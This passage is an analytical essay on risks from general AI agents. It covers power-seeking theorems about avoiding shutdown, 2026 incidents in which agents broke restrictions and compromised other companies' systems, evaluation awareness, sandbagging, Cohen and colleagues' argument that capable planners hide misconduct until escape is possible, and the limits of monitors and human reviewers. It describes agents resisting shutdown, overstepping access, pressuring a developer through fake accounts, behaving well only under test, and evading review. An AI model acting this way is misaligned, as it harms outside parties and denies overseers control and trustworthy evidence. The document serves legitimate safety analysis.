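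### A theorem about shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument using Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

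"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, the most reward an agent could get from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. This measure doesn't depend on the agent's actual goal, and it rises when the agent has more options. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two others has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

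A simple example shows how this bears on shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up in any one of $k + 1$ states and will then stay there forever. One of them is shutdown. The agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so only the final state matters. If the rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest one. Shutdown is then best with probability $1/(k+1)$, and

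$$P(\text{avoiding shutdown is optimal}) = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With three alternatives to shutdown, the probability that the agent prefers one of them is 3/4, and with 99 it is 99%. The agent usually prefers an alternative because shutdown is one outcome among many, not because the calculation treats being off as unpleasant. The result also applies to an agent whose best outcome is to finish its work and then switch off, because switching it off early would prevent that outcome.

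Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't need independent draws. If shutdown is best under some set of rewards, swapping its reward with that of another final state makes the other state best. Every arrangement of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so shutdown can't be best in a majority of the arrangements. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, including functions unrelated to the game's score.

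New skills and tools raise $k$ because they let an agent bring about outcomes it couldn't before. An agent that can only choose between three versions of a document has three alternatives to shutdown. An agent that controls ten separate things, each with two possible states (a payment made or not, a server running or not), has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, alternatives, and the probability rises to 99.9%. Most of the increase comes early, and going from 99 alternatives to 1,024 adds less than one percentage point. Beyond that, extra skills hardly strengthen the agent's reason to avoid shutdown, but they can still greatly improve its chances of succeeding.

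### Random goals and trained goals

The 99% is not the probability that a real agent would resist shutdown, because developers don't draw goals at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. If developers have often rewarded an agent for stopping when told to, its goals probably come from a small and unusual part of the range the theorem covers. But training can also encourage an agent to resist shutdown, since an agent that stops halfway through a task usually earns no reward for it.

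Some philosophers think the formal results support much less than people have drawn from them. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants that goals are random and finds that decision theory then implies a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's own desires, or keep more choices open, but no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list. David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), argues that the leading theorems do not establish that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity. Keeping one's options open falls far short of taking over, and Turner and colleagues themselves say that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others.

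The theorem is also limited to optimal policies. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments, and that real agents usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a version for policies that fall short of optimal by a limited amount.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that the agent act optimally. It assumes only that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. For example, a decision-maker might receive a number from 1 to 6 and choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It isn't optimizing anything, yet it chooses B for five of the six numbers. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the player can reach most outcomes only by staying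 alive, so most settings lead to those outcomes. The result doesn't apply to a decision-maker that chooses A whatever the number is.

This answers the complaint about optimality well, but not the complaint about random goals. "Most settings" still means most of all possible settings, and developers are trying to find unusual ones. The theorems show that an agent doesn't need human or animal instincts to avoid being switched off, but they provide very little evidence about how often trained agents will do so.

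Carlsmith's argument starts from a system that already has a wrong goal and would achieve more of it with more power, so it does not rely on goals being random. The disagreement is then over whether training that penalizes the power-seeking developers observe also teaches the agent to avoid power-seeking they would not observe. That depends on how widely good behaviour generalizes.

### Capability without power

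Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that a very capable system need not be powerful. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they group AI with electricity and the internet and reject treating it as something like a separate species. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can let AI systems become more capable while limiting their power. This is close to the distinction between capability and efficacy. An agent can't cut off town B if it has no way to affect the grid, however capable it is.

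The distinction between capability and power is sound, but the two are not independent. An agent that is good enough at hacking or persuasion can get access that nobody meant to grant, which raises its efficacy. Companies also give agents access deliberately, because agents are of little use without it. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes in particular that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, though it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

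Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed part of their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also gave too little weight to how uneven AI abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly agents could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will need continued investment as capabilities grow.

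They still reject the view that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, which they say assumes an endless list of possible harms. They propose identifying specific dangers and building defences against each, starting with cyberattacks, which agents can carry out on their own, and including biological and military risks. This is a reasonable response to generality. An agent with many skills has many ways around a safeguard, but there may be only a few ways to kill very large numbers of people, so defending the targets could be easier than anticipating every method. This approach is less helpful against an agent that slowly gains money and influence without attacking anything.

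Agents' unreliability also offers some protection. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it makes a sudden takeover unlikely for now, but expects the gap to close. Long plans are sensitive to small error rates. If one failure ruins a 100-step plan, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, and one that does so 99.9% of the time succeeds in 90%. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better than either, so a few improvements could quickly remove much of this protection.

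### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps. In September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. The web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls it one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control.

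The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three ingredients: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in a real system rather than in a laboratory. Carlsmith's three conditions describe only the AI system and leave out the environment, which is the part Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize.

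The panel's immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were missing and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. Its more serious lesson is that current training methods can produce agents that have their own goals, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. The panel concludes that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents, which may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

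The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and it doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It also makes no recommendations. According to the brief, some experts find the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, plausible, others find them highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to that passage and to much else in the brief. They argue that the developers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result and not a system failure. They think talk of misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model, and that existing liability for corporate misconduct is reason enough to act. They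 also warn against reading agents' written reasoning as evidence of humanlike intentions.

They are right that OpenAI is responsible, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known control methods would have prevented the breach. But a company can be negligent and its agents also misaligned. The idea that harmful shortcuts follow logically from a fixed goal and blocked routes is very nearly the instrumental convergence argument, which doesn't depend on humanlike intentions either. Carlsmith's definition of planning requires only that people can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has goals and a model of the world.

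According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Even such a modest goal led them into another company's systems. The incident is weaker evidence about generality, because these agents were practising hacking, and a specialized hacking agent might have done the same.

Kapoor and Narayanan find this case somewhat reassuring because the behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. That is a fair reading, but the case can't show how many agents have hidden their traces well.

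### Failures without a misaligned agent

General agents can also cause widespread harm when none of them has a wrong goal, for example through a shared fault. Suppose 1,000 organizations each use a different AI system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. About ten will fail in a typical year, and the other organizations can help. If all 1,000 use the same model and the fault lies in the model, the average number of failures is the same, but they all happen together in one year out of 100, when no organization is left to help the others.

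Narrow systems can share faults too, but usually within one industry. A flaw in a popular credit-scoring program affects lenders but not hospitals. When one general model handles loan applications, hospital schedules and power company maintenance, a single bad update can disrupt all three. Buying from several developers only partly reduces this risk, because models from different companies make some of the same mistakes, as Humanity's First Exam showed.

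Harm can also come from the way agents interact. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described a small case in which two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the other at 1.270589 times the first one's. Together, these rules raised the prices by about 27% every round, until one copy cost more than $23 million. Each rule made some sense by itself, and each program did what its owner wanted.

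The damage was trivial because the programs could only change a price. General agents can negotiate, place orders, write code and adjust to each other's behaviour, so nobody can predict the problem by multiplying two numbers. Carlsmith notes that interactions between separate systems may produce goal-directed behaviour nobody designed, and that a well-coordinated set of specialized systems can act like one general agent.

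The UN panel adds that AI failures can cross company and national borders, and that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Either bookseller, looking only at its own records, would have found a pricing program that worked as intended. This limited view is one argument for the reporting duties that some laws now impose.

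## Why testing gives less assurance as agents become more general

Incident reports come only after a fault has caused damage, so engineers prefer to find faults beforehand, usually by testing a system on the job it will do. This method works well when the system has only one job.

### Testing for a known purpose

Safety engineers ordinarily start by defining a product's intended use. An infusion pump, for example, delivers certain drugs at certain rates to a patient in a hospital bed. The engineers then list the hazards of that use, such as an air bubble in the line, a flat battery or a nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0, and test the pump against each one. If a hospital wants to use the pump in a helicopter, the engineers go back to the list and add vibration and low air pressure.

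Self-driving cars followed a similar order. According to Skorburg, Waymo first deployed its cars, with safety drivers, in marked areas of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was reliably sunny. By June 2026, the company's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same roads. Skorburg points out that companies release language-model agents in nearly the opposite order, with a huge range of abilities first and reliability lagging far behind.

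The procedure fails at its first step when the agent is general. A company that sells one agent for every kind of office work can't specify a particular use, so it can't complete the list of hazards, and its tests cover only the hazards that someone listed. Even if each test is excellent, the company has no reason to think that the tests resemble what users will ask for.

Developers can list the worst outcomes an agent could cause instead of listing its uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for several kinds of catastrophe. For misalignment, it lists eight pathways, including planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models and a model copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic's argument includes the claim that this "threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disagrees, arguing that Anthropic designed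 its defences with those eight pathways in mind, so success against them is weak evidence about a ninth. Success against dangers that nobody had specifically prepared for would be better evidence. Mowshowitz also notes that the analysis concentrates on intentional harm, while most of the harm in OpenAI's 2026 incidents was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

Testers can work from a list of outcomes, which is much shorter than a list of uses. They can also list properties of the system itself. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues include how long a system runs without a reset, whether it can alter its own inputs and outputs, and whether an operator can interrupt it. An agent that runs for weeks without a reset has more time to drift from its specification, whatever its job is. A list of such properties stays useful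 when the task changes. It helps testers decide where to look, but it doesn't show how often the agent will fail.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a tester does settle on one use and the agent passes every test. If the agent fails each task independently with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

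$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the agent could still fail 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a user who gives it ten tasks a day might see a failure every hundred days, while a company that runs a million tasks a day might see 1,000 failures daily.

Those 3,000 tests cover one type of task with one tool. A more general agent might do 50 types of task and use one, two or three of 20 tools on each. For each type of task, it could select its tools in 1,350 ways (20 single tools, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three).

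| What the tester covers | Combinations | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One type of task, one tool | 1 | 3,000 |
| 50 types of task, one to three of 20 tools | 67,500 | about 200 million |
| The same, when the order of the tools matters | 362,000 | about 1.1 billion |

Order sometimes matters, as with the confidential file and the email. A large developer could probably afford to run 200 million short tests, but checking the results is harder, because a person who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,700 working years.

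Testers can estimate an agent's overall failure rate without testing each combination separately. If they draw 3,000 tasks at random from everything users ask for and the agent fails none of them, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%, however many combinations there are. This is a good reason to test agents on samples of real work, but a low overall rate can hide a combination that fails every time. If one task in 10,000 involves such a combination, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random tests will miss it, and at a million tasks a day the agent will then fail about 100 times daily in the same way. The sample also reflects only the work users had when the testers drew it, and people keep finding new work for a general agent.

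Even random sampling is an impractical way to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. For an agent that does a million tasks a day, one catastrophe in ten years is one in 3.65 billion tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, a developer would need about 11 billion tests without a catastrophe, which is thirty years of work at a million tasks a day. Narrow systems have this problem too, so the designers of airliners and nuclear plants also use evidence from how the machine is built to argue that it is safe. Developers of language models have much less evidence of this kind, because the models' inner workings came from training and no engineer specified them part by part.

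### When results carry over

The figure of 200 million is much too pessimistic because it assumes that testing one combination provides no information about any other. An agent that reads dates correctly on invoices will probably read them correctly in contracts. If every failure came from a single type of task or a single tool, a tester could examine the 50 types and 20 tools separately, in 210,000 tests. A task with three tools could then still fail 0.4% of the time, because the risks from the task type and the three tools add up. Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of settings, since one or two settings are enough to trigger most faults in ordinary programs. Here, covering all 1,190 pairs would take at most 3.6 million tests.

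Test results carry over to untested tasks when the model does both kinds of task in the same way, and when the untested tasks don't change something that was constant in all the tests. CoinRun shows how the second condition can fail without anyone noticing. The coin was always on the right in training, so nobody could have predicted from a perfect record on those levels what the agent would do when the coin was elsewhere. Similarly, Claude's good conduct in chats didn't reliably predict its conduct in agent work. Kelly and colleagues also found that the best models made elementary mistakes, so it is unsafe to skip testing an agent on easy tasks just because it passed the hard ones.

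The reply from shared structure is therefore strongest for ordinary mistakes on tasks that resemble the tests. It is weaker for misconduct, because a combination of tools can create an opportunity that neither tool offers alone. An agent may behave well in tests where it can edit code or approve changes but not both. Those tests don't show what it will do when it can approve its own edits. Testers can skip thousands of combinations by concentrating on the few that create such opportunities, but only if they think of the right ones.

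### What the tester managed to elicit

Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a bank's computers. A low score on these tests is reassuring, but it shows only what the model did with particular instructions, tools and time. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and a low score caused by poor elicitation looks the same as one caused by a lack of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 30 points between two setups. A tester who had tried only the weaker setup would have underestimated the model and seen no sign of the error.

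The number of attempts also matters. If a model can find a working attack once in 100 tries, a tester who makes ten tries has about a 90% chance of finding no working attack. An attacker who makes 1,000 tries is almost certain to succeed, as long as there is an easy way to tell which try worked.

Testers reduce this problem by giving the model better tools, expert instructions, many attempts and sometimes further training on the dangerous task. Each of these requires someone who knows the field. Testing a chess program requires chess players, but testing a general agent requires virologists, locksmiths, fraud investigators and specialists in subjects the company may not have considered. After release, millions of users continue to discover what the model can do, and some will be better at this than the testers were.

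A model might also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited its model's performance on long software tasks as part of the evidence that the model had limited abilities, so it had to consider whether sandbagging could have distorted the results. Further training can bring out a hidden ability if the tester has good examples to train on, but such examples may not exist for abilities beyond those of any human expert.

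### When a model recognizes the test

Tests of conduct have a different weakness, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names, a conveniently placed temptation or a mailbox with only five messages. The tendency to notice these clues is called evaluation awareness.

It can undo the arithmetic of clean tests. Suppose a model recognizes a share $r$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests are informative, so the limit on its failure rate in real use becomes

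$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,(1-r)}$$

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1% if $r = 0.9$, and to 10% if $r = 0.99$. If the model recognizes every test, the tests set no limit, and adding more of the same kind doesn't help. Testers rarely know $r$. They can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

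Good evidence shows that models sometimes recognize tests, but how much this changes their behaviour varies. According to Upstox, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was being evaluated, and Anthropic found a "moderate effect", generally toward better compliance. Anthropic reported that the later Claude Opus 4.8 showed hints of evaluation awareness and tended to reason about how graders would score its outputs, with apparently modest effects. In peralice's small experiment, mentioning a behaviour benchmark had a much larger effect on Claude Fable 5.2's cheating. In its March 2026 review, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness might weaken the results of the alignment tests.

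Better test results therefore don't necessarily show that a model has become safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by AISI in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better, but they disagree on whether the cause is better training or better recognition of tests. More tests of the same sort can't settle the question, because both explanations predict the same good scores.

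Evidence from real use avoids some of this problem, since there is no test to recognize. Anthropic supplements its tests with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and with observations from pilot use. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 also rested partly on weeks of deployment without a major incident. But to collect evidence from real use, a company has to use the model before the company has the assurance it wants.

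### Cohen and colleagues' argument

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (published in *Science* in 2024), take this difficulty to its limit. They argue that nobody can test a sufficiently capable long-term planner both safely and informatively. By a long-term planner they mean an agent that prefers one plan to another because it expects the plan to serve its goal better over a long period. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible over years is their main example. The argument can be set out in six steps:

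1. Such an agent chooses whichever plan it expects to achieve the most in the long run.
2. People can withhold its reward or otherwise obstruct its goal. If it could take that power away from them and get away with it, it would usually achieve more.
3. A sufficiently capable agent can tell whether it has a real chance of doing so. When it has none, its best plan is to behave well.
4. A test either gives the agent a real chance to escape human control or does not.
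5. If it does, the test is unsafe, because an agent that fails it has escaped.
6. If it does not, a dangerous agent behaves as well as a safe one, so good behaviour doesn't distinguish them.

The sixth step applies to evidence in general. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous. If dangerous and safe agents are equally likely to pass a test, the chance is still 10% after the agent passes. If safe agents always pass but dangerous ones fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. How much assurance a pass gives therefore depends on how well the third step holds.

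One objection is that the fourth step leaves out staged opportunities, where the agent believes it can escape but can't. Testers use such traps, and an agent that falls for one reveals, at no risk, that it would try to escape. But traps are better at exposing danger than at establishing safety, because when an agent ignores one, the tester can't tell whether it has good intentions or recognized the trap. The more capable the agent is, the more plausible the second explanation becomes.

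The objection that philosophers have raised against the power-seeking theorems can also be raised against the second step, which assumes an agent that consistently maximizes something. Today's agents don't clearly do that. Cohen and colleagues exclude systems that merely imitate people, even though people plan ahead too. Language-model agents are hard to classify because they start as imitators of human writing and then go through more and more reinforcement learning.

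Testing each model in turn and stopping when the results worsen may not show developers when agents have become "sufficiently capable". Tests still work below that level, but an agent's results could improve just as it learns to recognize traps. A developer who watched only the scores would then think the model had become safer.

Recent incidents involved a milder form of the same choice between safety and information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, was in transcripts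 that this search had missed. A broader scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others as severe.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the internet access in AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 was deliberate. The test showed that the model would put pressure on a stranger more convincingly than a sealed simulation probably could have, but it exposed a real person to that pressure. The misconfigured tests are harder to interpret, because a model that believed it was in a simulation might have acted differently if it had known it wasn't. Anthropic still attributes the incidents partly to alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

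None of these agents fits Cohen and colleagues' description, because they took poor opportunities and left evidence behind, which a patient planner would not do. Cohen and colleagues' argument is convincing about the agents they define, and it gives developers a reason to worry about a clean test record from a very capable model, but it doesn't show that current tests are worthless.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow anyone to build sufficiently capable long-term planners. Developers who plan to keep building more capable agents need another way to argue that those agents are safe.

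### From inability to safeguards and trust

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. A test result is only one part of a safety case, and developers also have to explain why the result matters and what would make it misleading.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), and their categories still describe most of what companies argue. Developers who make an inability argument claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Those who make a control argument accept that it might be able to, and rely on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access. Those who make a trustworthiness argument claim that the system would behave well even where the safeguards could not stop it.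 In a fourth type of argument, people defer to the judgment of AI advisers that have earned credibility. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move away from inability arguments as systems became more powerful.

| Argument | What testers have to show | What generality adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model fails dangerous tasks even with the best elicitation | More dangerous tasks, and more ways to combine skills |
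| Control | The safeguards stop a model that is trying to get past them | More routes around each safeguard |
| Trustworthiness | The model behaves well where misconduct would succeed | More situations unlike the tests |

Inability is the simplest of these arguments to defend, because testers can show that a system can't do something, such as send an email, without understanding its motives. A control argument doesn't depend on motives either, because testers can assume the worst about the model and attack the safeguards. METR's *Updates* page describes two such exercises in 2026, one on Anthropic's internal monitoring and one on OpenAI's. Each took one or two people three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. Safeguards can also fail when nobody is attacking them. Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice a model going badly wrong, because the company did not notice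 the unintended internet access in its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

Judgments about whether a model is trustworthy depend most heavily on tests that the model may recognize. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to measure how likely more powerful AI systems are to work against the people in charge of them. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models better behaved or taught them to game the benchmarks.

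In practice companies mix the three, and often use inability to support the other two. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims both that Anthropic's assessment found the model well aligned and that the model was unable to undermine that assessment. The August report starts by claiming that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning without leaving written traces or disguising their actions. Anthropic concedes, as Mowshowitz notes, that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence for this claim comes largely from tests in which models did badly at hiding things, but a model that was good at hiding things might do badly on purpose.

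### METR's review of the August report

METR reviewed the misalignment section of that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. The reviewers agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training contributed less to their judgment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

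Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the draft.

Low capability is a sound reason for confidence in a particular model, but not in its more capable successors. If software time horizons double every 3.6 months and an agent would need a horizon four times as long to carry out some dangerous plan, agents would reach that horizon in about seven months. The August report covered models up to July 15, more than three months before METR's review appeared. By then, METR had already published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, in which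 case even a careful extrapolation would give little warning.

The company's own risk ratings have risen, as expected. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. The rating was still very low in February 2026 but had risen to low by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The trend is only suggestive, because the ratings are broad verbal categories and the reports did not define the risk identically.

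A clearer example is whether models could automate research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of stronger evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

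In June, METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning they could run for a time outside the company's control. It also noted that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. By November, METR had also changed its view on automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

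An inability argument can still hold for a more capable model if testers build harder tests and the model fails them. But each round takes longer, because tasks that challenge the newest agents would take a human expert days or weeks, and someone has to design and grade them. Meanwhile, the case for safety has to rely more on safeguards and alignment training, the parts of Anthropic's case in which Jurkovic and colleagues had the least confidence.

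## What human reviewers can and cannot supervise

The most familiar safeguard is a person who checks what a machine is doing and can stop it. Many laws, including the EU's AI Act, require one, and companies that sell AI systems routinely tell users to check the results. How much the reviewer catches depends on what the job demands, how fast the agent works, and how people behave when a machine is nearly always right.

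### What the job demands

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its payroll to a new provider. The agent writes a program to convert the old records, works out how tax rules apply to overtime, emails employees for missing details and changes the payment instructions at the bank. A human supervisor has to know enough about each subject to recognize mistakes, and must also follow the plan from step to step, foresee side effects and intervene before harm is done.

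If the agent only converted records, one programmer could supervise it. But a programmer probably won't notice that the agent has taxed overtime at the wrong rate, and an accountant probably won't notice that the program drops every employee with an accent in their name. Even experts tend to trust AI too much just outside their own field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

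The company could assign each part to a specialist, but then nobody would follow the whole plan, and some mistakes are visible only to someone who does. For instance, rounding working hours to the nearest quarter hour is harmless while the programmer is testing the conversion, but it underpays people if it is still in place when their payslips are produced. Side effects can also appear where no specialist is looking. The door-entry system might stop recognizing staff because the agent changed their employee numbers. A person also needs a few minutes to refocus after each change of subject, while the agent keeps working.

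### How many reviewers an agent needs

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing every action would require 17 people working without breaks. A random 5% sample is 100 actions, which one person can review in 50 minutes, but any given harmful action then has only a 5% chance of being reviewed.

Random checks are good at finding repeated mistakes. If a reviewer checks a random 5% of actions and the agents make the same mistake 59 times, there is a 95% chance that the reviewer sees it at least once. But random checks are a poor defence against a single harmful action, such as emptying a bank account.

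Choosing which actions to review by risk can work much better. If a ranking puts 90% of the harmful actions in the riskiest 5%, the same reviewer has a 90% chance of seeing any given harmful action. The number of risky actions may also be small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models and classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. At that rate, 16 of the 2,000 actions would need review, leaving one reviewer almost four minutes for each.

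However, nearly half of the actions in that sample came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and a customer service agent might send one every ten actions. At 2,000 actions an hour, it would send 200 emails, and checking each for 30 seconds would take two reviewers.

The ranking of steps by risk also has to be right. A company can list the dangerous steps in a payroll transfer, but no such list is complete for an agent that does every kind of office work. Some harm comes from a sequence of actions that each look safe. An agent trying to avoid review could also choose steps that rank as safe.

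### Why people miss what they review

These figures are all probabilities that a reviewer sees a harmful action, not that the reviewer recognizes it as harmful. Psychologists have studied this kind of recognition since long before language models existed.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plant operators, describes the central difficulty. Designers automate the parts of a job they can, then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice but has to step in at the most unusual and difficult moments. As the automation improves, those moments become rarer and the operator is less prepared for them.

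People also often defer to automated systems, a tendency researchers call automation bias. People overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compares this research with 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people cannot reliably provide the protection that any of the three approaches is meant to ensure.

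In practice, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several parts of the United States trusted an algorithm too little, often overriding its advice to release defendants, which increased detention. In experiments, automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

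Most of these studies concern a single prediction, such as a risk score, and not all of them are discouraging. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. But they were making one kind of decision in a field they knew, and the reviewer of a general agent often isn't. Green also objects that requiring human review can lead an organization to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, and then shift the blame for errors to a reviewer who had little chance of catching them. This objection applies almost unchanged to agents.

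Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on agents. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to request permission for individual actions by default, and users approved 97% of these requests. Because most commands are harmless, that figure alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits what many writers call approval fatigue.

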